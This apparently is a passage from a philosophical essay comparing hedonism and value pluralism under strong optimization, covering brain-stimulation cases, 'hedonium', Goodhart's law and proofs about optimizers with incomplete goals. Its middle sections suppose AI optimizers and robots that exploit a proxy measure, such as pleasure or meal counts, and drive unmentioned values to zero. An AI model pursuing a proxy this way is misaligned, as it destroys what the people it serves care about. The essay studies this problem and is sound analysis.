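The best-described human case is a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Electrodes implanted in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward, had eased his symptoms. When he needed a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his feelings from 1 to 10. His answers appear in Nautilus.

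| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the patient smiled hugely and said it was like being high on drugs. He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, which left him feeling more or less normal. The next day he asked to be a "little happier" for the next few weeks, and Synofzik refused. In a 2012 paper on the case, Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins saw no convincing objection in principle to raising a healthy person's mood in this way, but thought the risks, expense and lack of evidence of any benefit counted against doing it for now.

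This is much better evidence of pleasure than B-19's button, because the man described how he felt. At 5 volts he was ecstatic and anxious at once, so his pleasure wasn't just relief from anxiety. But he was only one patient, giving ratings during a short test, and other people have reacted differently to electrodes in the same region. In 2008 Schlaepfer and his colleagues reported on depressed patients who felt no pleasure from the current and usually couldn't tell whether it was on. One of them suddenly decided to visit Cologne Cathedral, and another wanted to take up bowling again after twelve years, which sounds more like wanting than liking.

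Stimulating other regions has sometimes caused an unmistakable feeling. According to *Affect before diagnosis* (2026), a review of research on emotion and the brain, some people with Parkinson's disease laugh when doctors stimulate the subthalamic nucleus, and they say they really are amused. Others cry but say they aren't sad. If patients were only guessing at their feelings from what their bodies were doing, we would expect those who cry to report sadness. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) presents a case with a video recording.

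So doctors can very likely cause pleasure directly, at least for a few minutes in some people. None of these cases shows that anyone could make a person intensely happy for years. With repeated drug use, for example, the brain's pleasure mechanisms may respond less and less while the person wants the drug more. Nobody could build the widower's implant today, because it would have to match the pleasure of friendship for as long as the friendships would have lasted. But a strong optimizer could redesign the brain as well as the electrode, or produce pleasure without a brain.

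### Hedonium

The EA Forum's *Hedonium* credits the word to Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). Shulman uses "hedonium" for computronium (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible) that is optimized for pleasure, and "dolorium" for its counterpart optimized for pain. People were already using "orgasmium" for much the same thing as hedonium. Pearce, in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, prefers "utilitronium", though the EA Forum notes that this can also mean matter arranged to produce whatever a utilitarian thinks is ultimately valuable, such as satisfied preferences.

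In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how an AI might produce pleasure without its usual causes, in a passage that Pablo Stafforini's website quotes under the heading *Hedonium*. An AI whose final goal was pleasure would run digital minds in a state of euphoria. To save resources, it would leave out every mental faculty that wasn't essential to feeling pleasure, and might simulate only the reward circuitry.

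Filling a galaxy with pleasure this way would require that a computer program can feel something, and that it would still feel pleasure after the AI had removed nearly everything else a mind does. Nobody knows whether either is true. Research has also found that wanting something is distinct from liking it, so a designer who copied the circuits that keep a rat pressing a pedal might create programs that crave without feeling pleasure.

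Shulman also assumes that pleasures could be far more intense than any we know. He points out that there was no evolutionary pressure to make pleasure as strong as possible. Dying reduces an animal's number of offspring far more than a single mating increases it, so an animal may well feel a deadly injury more strongly than an orgasm, but we can't infer from this what a designed mind could feel. Shulman's argument removes one reason to expect a low limit on pleasure, though it doesn't show how high the limit is.

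Shulman asks whether pleasure and pain can be produced equally efficiently. He would expect hedonium to yield as much pleasure per joule as dolorium yields pain, because both need similar mental machinery. One commenter objected that pain is much easier to cause than pleasure. Shulman replied that this difference comes from how evolution wired animals, and that artificial minds needn't share it. Knutsson adds that Shulman leaves out the cost of making the hardware, which could be lower for pain. If it is, hedonists should worry more about who would control such technology, but they would still prefer a galaxy of hedonium to a galaxy of choirs.

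Hedonium doesn't have to be extremely intense either. Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, considers robots that spread through space turning planets into pleasure, where each further gain on a planet takes more resources than the last. Suppose that the first 50 units of pleasure on a planet take 10 units of resources and the next 50 take 90. With 100 units of resources, the robots could produce 100 units of pleasure on one planet, or 50 on each of ten planets, for a total of 500. Trammell concludes that they would produce many mediocre experiences instead of a few superb ones. If they had limited time and new planets became harder to reach, they would eventually produce more pleasure by going back to improve the old ones.

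### Doubts that would change what hedonium is like

Pearce says that orgasmic bliss has no "intentional object" (it isn't about anything), so it might not count as pleasure on a strict attitudinal account. But the optimizer could make a simple mind that was endlessly delighted by a pebble, just as an implant could make the widower pleased about his wallpaper. This would use more resources than producing raw feeling, but the result would still contain no friendship and hardly any knowledge.

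Armstrong (2015) argues in *Hedonium's semantic problem* that the symbols in a mind have meaning only if they correspond to things in reality, so copying the description of a happy state over and over might not create any more happiness. If he is right, the optimizer would have to give its minds a world to live in and perhaps make them quite complex, which would limit how much pleasure it could get from a given quantity of matter. However, it could still use living human brains with well-placed electrodes. These already have whatever complexity pleasure needs, at least if they have had some ordinary life first, and most pluralists would find rows of them no better than hedonium.

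Two hedonists might disagree about what to build. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), imagine two people who both accept classical utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and pain matter. The two would still have to agree on which physical structures produce pleasure most efficiently and which experiences are best, including many nobody has ever had. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if there are no objective moral facts, there is little reason to expect such agreement. Relying on shared human preferences to reach it would, they write, be "like two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack".

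A hedonist could answer that how pleasant an experience feels is a psychological fact, which people can agree about without believing in moral facts. This is a good answer if all pleasures share a felt quality that comes in degrees. It is weaker if they don't, because then someone has to decide how to compare a new kind of ecstasy with an old one. Either way, disagreement among hedonists wouldn't bring them any closer to pluralists. Two hedonists might each think the other's hedonium was mostly a waste, and a pluralist could think so about both.

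A future built for pleasure need not be simple. The goal of winning at Go is easy to state, but the programs that achieve it are very complicated. As Wei Dai writes in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010), "Simple values do not necessarily lead to simple outcomes either." An optimizer filling a galaxy with hedonium would have to learn a great deal of physics and travel between the stars. This future would contain knowledge, but few pluralists would be much reassured by that, because the knowledge might exist only in machines that felt nothing, and the optimizer would keep it only while it was useful.

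### What could prevent the disagreement

Hedonists and pluralists would never disagree in practice if great and lasting pleasure were impossible without real friends, real knowledge and real freedom. The patient at 4 volts is some evidence against this, as is anyone who has been happy for years with friends who were only pretending. But a false friend still says kind things, and perhaps no mind could be very happy for long without company that at least seemed real. In that case, the optimizer would have to simulate the company, and hedonists would not object to a convincing imitation. The practical disagreement would disappear only if imitations always gave less pleasure than the real goods for the same resources.

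The disagreement between hedonism and pluralism would also be much smaller if the implant produced only modest pleasure. If direct methods could never produce more pleasure than a hot bath, a hedonist would still recommend singing in the choir. There is no good evidence that the limit is this low, but there is also very little evidence about pleasures much stronger than the ones people already have.

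Dai's main argument suggests how hedonists and pluralists might end up agreeing even if hedonium is possible. He imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human and one more, an overwhelming desire to fill the universe with hedonium. While the alien is unable to do this, it behaves much like anybody else. If it hands its values to a superintelligent AI, the future will consist mostly of hedonium, although the alien's values are as complex as ours. Dai suspects human values could have a similar effect, because most of them may be easy to satisfy with the resources of a galaxy, leaving only a few to determine what happens to the rest of the universe.

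Suppose a pluralist thinks that friendship is worth at most 1,000 units in total and that the value of pleasure has no limit. She has a million units of resources, each of which can produce one unit of either. If friendship counts for slightly more than pleasure until it reaches its limit, she will use 1,000 units on friendship and the other 999,000 on pleasure. A hedonist would use the whole million on pleasure, so they disagree about only 0.1% of the resources. Dai notes that this kind of reasoning requires the values to add up separately. If pleasure were worth much less to her when the person feeling it had no friends, she couldn't just produce her 1,000 units of friendship and turn the remaining resources into hedonium. And if she thinks each new friendship is worth as much as the last, with no limit, she has no reason to stop at 1,000.

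## Why would strong optimization separate the two theories?

An optimizer could search so many ordinary options that the most pleasant one is no longer the one with the most friendship or knowledge. Or it could find a new kind of option that produces pleasure without them. Searching more ordinary options causes only mild disagreement between the theories, but a new way of producing pleasure can cause a lot, depending on the version of pluralism.

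### The best of a million ordinary options

Tall men tend to be better at basketball, but the best player in the world isn't the tallest man. Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2015) explains this with an example in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are unrelated. If ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, he estimates that about 500 are 3 above. Probably none of the ten is exceptionally conscientious, but about a dozen of the 500 should be at least 2 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness. Those dozen will be richer than a typical member of the ten, so the richest people are clever but not the cleverest.

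The same thing should happen when an optimizer compares possible lives. Suppose each life has a score for pleasure and another for overall value as a pluralist sees it, both in standard deviations from the average. If the two scores follow a bivariate normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) with correlation r, then lives with a pleasure score of h have an average pluralist score of rh. In Lewis's example, a score of 4 on one scale goes with an average of only 2 on the other. He calls the multiplier of 0.5 an R-square, but it is r, and the R-square would be 0.25.

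The correlation between pleasure and overall value could easily be higher than that, since pluralists count pleasure too. If r = 0.9 and there are a million options, the most pleasant will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average for pleasure. Its pluralist score will be about 4.4 on average, while the pluralist's favourite will score about 4.9. As the number of options grows, the chance that both theories rank the same one first falls towards zero, so with enough options the hedonist and the pluralist will almost certainly choose differently. But on average the hedonist's choice will be 90% as far above the mean pluralist score as the pluralist's own choice, which a pluralist could accept.

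### Where the train lines part

Scott Alexander applied Lewis's idea to ethics in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018). He describes a child who learns the word "happy" from examples. Her parents tell her that a millionaire with a loving family is happy and that a prisoner in chronic pain is sad. These examples don't settle whether happiness means positive emotion or satisfaction with one's life. Another child could learn the word from the same examples and form a slightly different concept. The two might not notice the difference until someone asked them whether Finns, who rate their lives highly, are happier than Costa Ricans, who report more positive emotion.

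Alexander thinks people learn morality like this too. Every moral system has to fit the familiar cases, so under all of them giving to charity is right and stealing from the poor is wrong. He borrows the names Mediocristan for the region where the systems agree and Extremistan for the region where they don't. In Extremistan, he says, utilitarians should "tile the universe with rats on heroin", while religious believers should spend all their time singing hymns in giant cubes made of semiprecious stones.

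But Alexander then doubts that correlated tails are the right picture. The man with the strongest grip still has quite a strong arm, but a universe of euphoric nervous tissue is "completely abominable" from a religious point of view, not second-best. He suggests a map of the San Francisco Bay Area's trains instead. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line you take. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

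His doubt is justified. The bell-curve calculation applies only if the most pleasant options belong to the same population as the rest, and hedonium does not belong to that population. Friendship is a large part of why some ordinary lives are more pleasant than others, but it has nothing to do with why hedonium is pleasant, so we can't use a correlation calculated from ordinary lives to draw conclusions about hedonium.

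In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought's Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly expect theories of well-being, which now agree on goods like health, to diverge for two reasons. People will eventually have about as many instrumentally useful things as they can use, and will turn to whatever they think good in itself. Technology will also let them aim at much more specific kinds of well-being. The paper mainly compares hedonism with the theory that a person's life goes well if they get what they want. A life optimized for pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires left to satisfy, and further progress by the hedonist's standard could then be a loss by the other theory's.

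### A hundred units to spend

An example with invented numbers shows how large the disagreement could get. Someone has 100 units of resources to divide between friendship (f), knowledge (k) and direct production of pleasure (d). Total pleasure is

H = 4√f + 3√k + cd,

where c is the amount of pleasure that each unit of direct production yields. The square roots mean that friendship and knowledge have diminishing returns. The value that friendship and knowledge have apart from pleasure is

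G = 3√f + 4√k.

The hedonist maximizes only pleasure, H. One pluralist also values friendship and knowledge, G, and maximizes H + G. Another maximizes √(HG), so she considers a world worthless if it has no pleasure, or if it has no friendship or knowledge, however pleasant it is.

If direct production is unavailable, the hedonist should divide spending so that the last unit of friendship brings as much pleasure as the last unit of knowledge. An extra unit of friendship adds about 2/√f units of pleasure, and an extra unit of knowledge adds about 1.5/√k. Both equal 0.25 when f = 64 and k = 36. Both pluralists would prefer 50 of each, but the hedonist's split is almost as good by their standards. It gives H = 50 and G = 48, so the adding pluralist gets 98 out of a possible 99.0, and the multiplying pluralist gets 49.0 out of a possible 49.5.

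Once direct production is worth using, the hedonist puts resources into friendship only until the last unit brings no more pleasure than c, which gives f = 4/c². The same rule gives k = 2.25/c², and everything else goes to direct production. The last two columns of the table show how much of her own maximum each pluralist gets from the hedonist's choice.

| Pleasure per unit, c | Hedonist's split (f, k, d) | Adding pluralist | Multiplying pluralist |
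|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | 64, 36, 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 16, 9, 75 | 87% | 78% |
| 1 | 4, 2.25, 93.75 | 95% | 65% |
| 10 | 0.04, 0.02, 99.94 | 99.9% | 24% |
| 1,000 | almost everything in d | over 99.9% | 2.5% |

As c rises, the hedonist's split leaves the multiplying pluralist further below her best possible score. At c = 10, her best split would be about 13 units of friendship, 22 of knowledge and 65 of direct pleasure, which would score 142. The hedonist's split scores 34.7, less than the 49.0 she had before anyone discovered direct production. At c = 1,000, her score is still about 34.6, because H is about 100c and G is 12/c, so their product stays close to 1,200. Her best possible score, meanwhile, rises to 1,388.

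The adding pluralist barely disagrees with the hedonist when direct production is very efficient. At c = 10 she would spend only about 0.12 units on friendship and the same on knowledge, because pleasure far outweighs everything else in her total. She disagrees most when direct production is only slightly better than friendship. At c = 0.43 the hedonist puts about 66 units into direct production and she would put in none, so the hedonist's allocation gives her 86% of her maximum. Valuing friendship and knowledge more highly doesn't stop her spending on them from shrinking toward zero unless their weight grows as fast as c. Even if she thought each point of G was worth c points of pleasure, at c = 1,000 she would spend only about 6 of her 100 units on them.

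Pluralists can respond differently to strong optimization, depending on whether they think enough extra pleasure can always make up for the loss of other goods. A pluralist can deny this without multiplying the goods together. Ranking options by √(HG) gives the same order as ranking them by log H + log G, so a pluralist who adds, but thinks each doubling of pleasure is worth only as much as the last, would make the same choices as one who multiplies. The percentages would differ, because they also depend on how she measures value. A pluralist might also resist the swap because she thinks there is an organic unity between pleasure and the things people take pleasure in.

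Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* also models the value of the future as a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is about 0.03. A single factor near zero brings the whole product near zero. This toy model isn't evidence that value works this way, but anyone who finds it natural should expect an optimizer that pursues only one factor to lose a lot of value.

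### Goodhart's law

Economists and computer scientists study a more general version of this problem under the name Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Moore had made much the same point when he said that pleasure might be a reliable sign of other goods only under actual conditions. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of four ways a measure can fail.

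In the regressional kind of Goodhart's law, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the option that scores highest on the measure isn't quite the best. Choosing the most pleasant of a million ordinary lives is an example. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this kind as the easiest to handle, since anyone who knows the correlation can correct for it.

The extremal kind occurs when optimization goes beyond the range in which the correlation held. It is harder to anticipate, because there may be no sign of it within that range. The implant and hedonium are examples of both this kind and the causal kind, in which raising the measure does nothing for the goal. For instance, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) imagines that long answers tend to be good ones because informative answers are both long and good. Someone who selects for length will get longer answers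 but no more information. Similarly, making friends can raise the widower's pleasure, but raising his pleasure with the implant won't make him any friends. In the remaining kind, the adversarial, somebody games the measure, as an implant salesman might in a city that rewards high happiness scores. Hedonism and pluralism could diverge even if nobody did this.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of optimizing a measure depends heavily on how often it differs from the goal by very large amounts. If the gaps follow a bell curve, huge ones are so rare that a very high pleasure score usually goes with a high pluralist score. If huge gaps are common enough, the options with the highest pleasure scores will mostly be those with the largest gaps. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless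 for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. In a loose sense, both terms apply to the multiplying pluralist, because the discovery of direct production harms her and later improvements to it are useless to her. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this work to cases where the gap isn't independent of the goal, which is the more realistic assumption here.

A hedonist will object to this vocabulary. Goodhart's law concerns a measure that stands in for what someone really wants, and she thinks pleasure is what we should really want. In her view, friendship was the stand-in, a rough guide to pleasure that people should drop when it stops being a good one. The results describe how much is lost by a pluralist's standards if a hedonist is in charge, but they can't show that those standards are right.

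### Goals that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each feature, but limited resources force the robot to make trade-offs. The paper proves that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted feature will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could better achieve its goal by moving resources from an omitted feature to an included one.

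Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof assumes that giving up some of a feature the goal omits always allows more of one it includes. In ordinary life, this is false of friendship and pleasure, at least up to a point. When direct production is unavailable, a hedonist who spends less than 64 units on friendship loses pleasure, so she doesn't cut her spending below that level, even though her goal doesn't include friendship. At c = 10, she has this reason to protect only the first 0.04 units. Direct production matters so much because it makes this assumption almost true.

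They also prove a stronger result: under two further conditions, the person's utility will eventually fall below any given level. First, for each level, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a compact set, which means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Second, at least one unmentioned feature must be able to fall low enough. They show that the first condition holds if, among other things, each additional unit of a feature adds less utility relative to the resources it uses. The adding pluralist doesn't meet this requirement, because she values the hundredth unit of direct pleasure as much as the first. So the result gives her no reason to expect such a fall, and in the example she loses almost nothing.

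Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition. In his example, true value is happiness x plus beauty y, and resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to 20. The best feasible world has about 3.32 of each. An optimizer that maximizes only happiness produces 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This lowers the world's value from 6 to 4.25 if it began with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if it began with 2 of each, even though the compactness condition holds. The second world avoids a loss because beauty can't go below zero. Neth adds that compactness also excludes people who think there is a limit to how bad things can be, though a badly chosen goal can plainly harm them.

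He proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance requires that any best possible world has more than the minimum of some unmentioned feature. Actual Balance requires that the present world has more than the minimum of some unmentioned feature, and that every feasible world with only the minimum of that feature would be worse than the present one.

The adding pluralist meets Minimal Balance at c = 10 because she wants a little friendship and knowledge, but she loses less than 0.1% of the possible value when she doesn't get them. Minimal Balance therefore guarantees a loss, but the loss may be too small for anyone to care about. She fails Actual Balance because she scores a world of pure direct pleasure at 1,000 and the old world at 98. The multiplying pluralist meets Actual Balance if we count G as a single feature, because she scores a world without any G at zero. A pluralist deciding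 whether to fear a hedonist optimizer could therefore ask whether any amount of pleasure would make up for losing all existing friendship and knowledge.

Putting friendship into the optimizer's goal may not be enough to protect it, however. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied goals that include everything people care about but trade those things off at different rates than people do. Optimizing such a goal leads to an efficient state, meaning one where no feature could increase without another decreasing. They prove, at least for worlds with bounded features, that if some efficient state is terrible, some goal of this kind leads to it. In their example, the goal of a robot that runs a restaurant includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but the robot may give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. The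 hedonist in the worked example resembles this robot because her score also rises with friendship and knowledge, but not by enough to protect them.

Cross and colleagues also show that two sets of values can agree almost everywhere and still send an optimizer to opposite extremes. They take human values and add a thin spike of high value at the worst possible state. A check of randomly chosen states would almost never find the spike, but a powerful optimizer would head for it. They admit that this construction isn't very natural and that they have shown only that such cases exist, not that they are likely. Hedonism, though, is a simple and very old theory that diverges from pluralism without an artificial spike. Many pluralists consider hedonium close to the worst use of a galaxy that doesn't involve suffering.

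### Pleasure supplied from outside

According to the paradox of hedonism, people who aim only at pleasure get less of it. If the same is true of an optimizer, it might seem that the optimizer would have to promote friendship and knowledge too, which would limit how far the two theories diverge.

But the paradox concerns people who aim at their own pleasure. The widower doesn't have to aim at anything if somebody else sets the controls of his implant. The optimizer can also pursue the widower's pleasure single-mindedly without spoiling it, because the optimizer isn't pursuing its own pleasure.

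If the best pleasures come only to people who are absorbed in something, the paradox of hedonism limits how an optimizer can produce them. It would have to get people absorbed, perhaps in a contest against an opponent who doesn't exist.

The worked example already allows for the paradox, since 4√f + 3√k can include all the extra pleasure that people get from loving friendship and knowledge for their own sakes. The coefficients 4 and 3 may be too low. If we multiply both by ten, then at c = 10 the hedonist spends 4 units on friendship, 2.25 on knowledge and the remaining 93.75 on direct production. Friendship and knowledge get more than before, but this is still far from the life that Sidgwick recommended.

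### When the agreement survives

Hedonists and pluralists will keep agreeing if producing pleasure directly is inefficient enough. In the example, the hedonist doesn't use direct production when c is 0.25 or less, because the last unit of friendship brings at least as much pleasure as direct production would.

That protection weakens as people get richer. A hedonist with B units to spend starts to use direct production once c is above 2.5/√B. If c = 0.1, a hedonist with 100 units would spend nothing on direct production, while one with 10,000 would spend 9,375 on it, 400 on friendship and 225 on knowledge. So greater wealth can separate the two theories even if the technology doesn't improve, which fits Moorhouse and MacAskill's expectation that people will run out of useful things to buy. The calculation assumes that the extra resources go to the same people. A civilisation that used them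 to create more people with friends might not run into diminishing returns.

Small changes are also fairly safe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an incomplete goal still leads to improvement near the starting point if it includes the features that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, and if the robot wastes nothing. The robot can safely go further only if people stop it and choose a new goal for the new situation. A government that makes its citizens happier by treating depression or shortening their commutes is making small changes of this kind, and pluralists have no reason to object.

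An optimizer can also deliberately stop short of the maximum. Cross and colleagues mention quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from some top fraction of the options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Suppose a planner considers the kinds of things that people already do, and one in a billion of these options amounts to making hedonium. If the planner picks at random from the most pleasant 1%, the chance of hedonium is one in ten million, whereas a planner that always took the most pleasant option would be certain to choose it. This works only while such options are rare. If one option in 200 were an implant more pleasant than any ordinary life, implants would make up half of the top 1%.

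Neth suggests a simpler safeguard, which he calls chill optimization. People pursue a goal until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better goal. They have to notice that things are getting worse, but they don't have to measure by how much. A hedonist and a pluralist could both follow this rule and still stop at different times. If pleasure kept rising while friendships disappeared, the multiplying pluralist might want to stop early, but the hedonist would see nothing going wrong.

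## Does pluralism fare better under the same optimizer?

Suppose a pluralist, rather than a hedonist, sets the optimizer's goal. Thomas Hurka's *The Best Things in Life* gives a typical list of goods: pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship. Many pluralists would add freedom. Someone comparing two choirs can be vague about what a unit of friendship is, but an optimizer needs a rule for counting each good. It will then look for whatever satisfies that rule with the fewest resources.

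### Telephone directories and blades of grass

If we measure knowledge in the obvious way, by counting justified true beliefs, we could do no better than to memorize telephone directories, as the epistemologist William Alston remarked. An optimizer using this measure might fill a galaxy with minds that did little but memorize directories.

*Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* (Treanor 2012) replies that such examples treat every true sentence as the same amount of truth. The sentence "Affan has a daughter and a son" contains more truth than "Affan has a daughter", and a sentence about how stars form may contain far more than one about the distance between two grains of sand. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky in swigs. *The Measure of Knowledge* (Treanor 2013) adds that if there are infinitely many truths, an adult is ignorant of as many as a ten-year-old, and suggests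 measuring knowledge by similarity instead of by counting. If Treanor is right, the optimizer might pursue truths about stars over truths about sand, but somebody would first have to turn the new measure into a rule it could use.

Hurka answers that some knowledge is more significant. In his Uehiro Lectures at Oxford, Hurka (2024) said that a fundamental scientific law is well worth knowing and the number of blades of grass in a lawn is not. In *Event Summary*, a report on the lectures, Joseph Moore (2024) writes that Hurka thinks knowledge is more valuable when it covers more objects, times and places, and when the knower uses it to explain more truths. An optimizer with this rule would ignore the directories. It might find the law that explains the most, put it into the smallest mind that could draw conclusions from it, and copy that mind as many times as possible.

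Hurka measures achievement in a similar way, by how many lesser goals someone reaches on the way to the main one. The main goal needn't be morally good, and winning a game can count. So the optimizer might set its minds to play an endless game of patience in which every move prepared for the next. Gwen Bradford measures achievement by effort instead, and Hooker (2015), in *The Elements of Well-Being*, also gives more weight to achievements that are extended and difficult. But difficulty depends on who is trying, so an optimizer could produce it with few resources by making minds so weak that they needed a lifetime of effort to tie a shoelace.

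Virtue might take even fewer resources to produce. In *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, Hurka (2019) argues that being pleased by someone else's happiness is virtuous, and significantly good, even if the other person isn't really happy. If so, the optimizer could produce virtue by making minds that are pleased by the imagined happiness of people who don't exist.

Suppose the rule counts two people as friends if each likes the other, wishes the other well and knows the feeling is mutual. Two very simple minds could meet these conditions for a second. Since every pair could count, a million minds could have almost 500 billion friendships. If the rule gave more weight to long friendships, the optimizer might make pairs of minds that had the same affectionate conversation for a billion years.

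### Choices among pebbles

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, the economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that any ranking of menus by freedom of choice that satisfies three plausible axioms must rank them by the number of options they contain.

- Any two menus with only one option offer the same freedom.
- A menu with two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
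- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Having to eat soup offers as much freedom as having to eat fish. By the third axiom, a choice of soup or bread then offers as much freedom as a choice of fish or bread. Repeating this step shows that all menus of the same length offer equal freedom, and by the second axiom, longer menus offer more. A choice among three grey pebbles therefore offers more freedom than a choice between marrying and staying single, so an optimizer using this measure would supply a great many trivial options.

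The economist Amartya Sen objected that a driver gains nothing of value from being offered a second car identical to the first except for a faulty gearbox. The philosopher Joseph Raz required options to be good enough before they count, which would exclude the pebbles. But *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson 2019) proves that Sen's condition conflicts with others that seem just as reasonable.

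Suppose the widower can choose between a friendly choir and an accomplished one, and this choice gives him some valuable freedom. If a third choir opens that is better than both in every way, he has no less freedom than before. By Sen's condition, however, the two older choirs add nothing to his valuable freedom once the third is available. So he would have just as much valuable freedom if the third choir were his only option, even though he would then have no choice. Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice isn't valuable in itself. A pluralist could reject one of his conditions instead, but her optimizer's behaviour would depend on which one she rejected.

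Some economists measure a person's freedom by counting only the options that the person likes best. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) describes Bob, who wants to be a doctor until the government closes the medical schools, and then comes to prefer farming. On a simple version of the measure, his change of mind makes him as free as he was before. Costella thinks such measures can avoid this result if they consider whether a choice lets people express what they care about. An optimizer could score highly on the simple version by creating people who are equally delighted by a thousand shades of wallpaper.

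A pluralist will say, surely rightly, that none of this is what she meant by knowledge, friendship or freedom. But every good on her list is difficult to define in a form that an optimizer could follow.

### Repairing the list

Even with good rules for counting each item, the pluralist has to combine the scores. If she adds them, she may get something close to hedonium, as in the worked example. If knowledge took fewer resources to produce than pleasure, and each further unit of it counted as much as the last, she might instead get a galaxy full of beings who know a great deal but have no friends and enjoy nothing.

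A pluralist could say that each good has diminishing returns. Hurka describes a "balancing" view, found in Brian Barry's work of 1965 and his own of 1993. On this view, if someone has had much pleasure and little knowledge, a little more knowledge benefits them more than a lot more pleasure would. The view fits an old idea that a well-rounded life is better than a one-sided one, and Barry and Hurka didn't propose it to avoid hedonium. It would usually favor a mix of goods over a single good. But Hurka admits that an immense amount of pleasure could still make a life without knowledge ideal.

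This repair requires specifying how quickly returns to each good diminish, and whether they diminish within each life or across the whole world. If they diminish within each life, the optimizer can avoid this by making more lives. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes other difficulties that arise if returns diminish across the world and total value has an upper limit. For example, the universe may contain countless other civilisations, and if the limit applies to all of them together, humanity's contribution is such a small part of the total that its returns hardly diminish.

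Suppose instead that the limit applies only to what humanity adds, with separate limits for good and bad things. Suppose also that one solar system of good lives reaches half the limit on good, and one solar system of bad lives reaches half the limit on bad. Then a civilisation spread over 10²² stars would lose about half of the achievable value if just one part in 10²² went badly.

Another repair is to require a minimum amount of each good. This rules out worlds with no friendship, but the optimizer will stay as close to the minimum as it can. If it has 1,000 units of resources and must spend at least 10 on each of five goods, it will spend 10 on each of four goods and 960 on whichever good yields the most value per unit. The pluralist also has to explain why value should jump at exactly 10. Some reasons for minimums predate worries about optimizers. Hurka argues, for example, that nobody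 should be left without basic necessities, because great achievements require material security. But that makes the minimum valuable as a means, and gives no reason to think that a world just below it is worth nothing.

A variety requirement would count repeated experiences for less, which would stop the optimizer from copying one perfect afternoon forever. People valued novelty well before this problem arose, and Frankena's list of goods includes adventure. But the requirement needs a standard for how different two afternoons must be to both count fully. If a new colour of wallpaper is enough, the requirement achieves almost nothing. *In Praise of Boredom*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, points out that people don't want to get bored with breathing, so the requirement also needs exceptions for some repeated experiences. It also has to apply across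 lives as well as within them, because a billion people could live the same varied life without any of them getting bored.

The pluralist could also require that goods come together, as the hybrid view of well-being does. Derek Parfit's 1984 version adds that pleasure in the wrong things might have little or no value. Susan Wolf and Shelly Kagan have defended related views. They were answering familiar objections to lives of mindless pleasure and to joyless lives of achievement, so this repair has independent support too. As Hurka explains, the pleasure must be taken in the worthwhile activity itself, since someone who reads poetry while enjoying chocolate isn't thereby enjoying the poetry. The optimizer therefore couldn't meet the requirement by storing telephone directories in one part of a mind and producing bliss in another.

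However, the strictest version implies that chocolate adds nothing to anyone's life. It also implies that if Tiger Woods played golf only for the money, his golf would be worth no more to him than counting the blades of grass on the course. Hurka finds that hard to accept. Even if goods must be combined, the optimizer could still make tiny minds that each knew one law of physics and were delighted by it.

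Forethought's essay gives a general reason why most of these repairs won't stop repetition. If separate parcels of resources contribute independently to the total value, some arrangement must yield the most value per unit of resources, and the best plan is to repeat it. That arrangement might be a planet with a long history, or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. The repairs give the pluralist reason to prefer the planet. A galaxy of identical planets would be strange, but a pluralist might be content with it because the inhabitants could have friends, learn things and enjoy themselves.

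### A future that lacks only boredom

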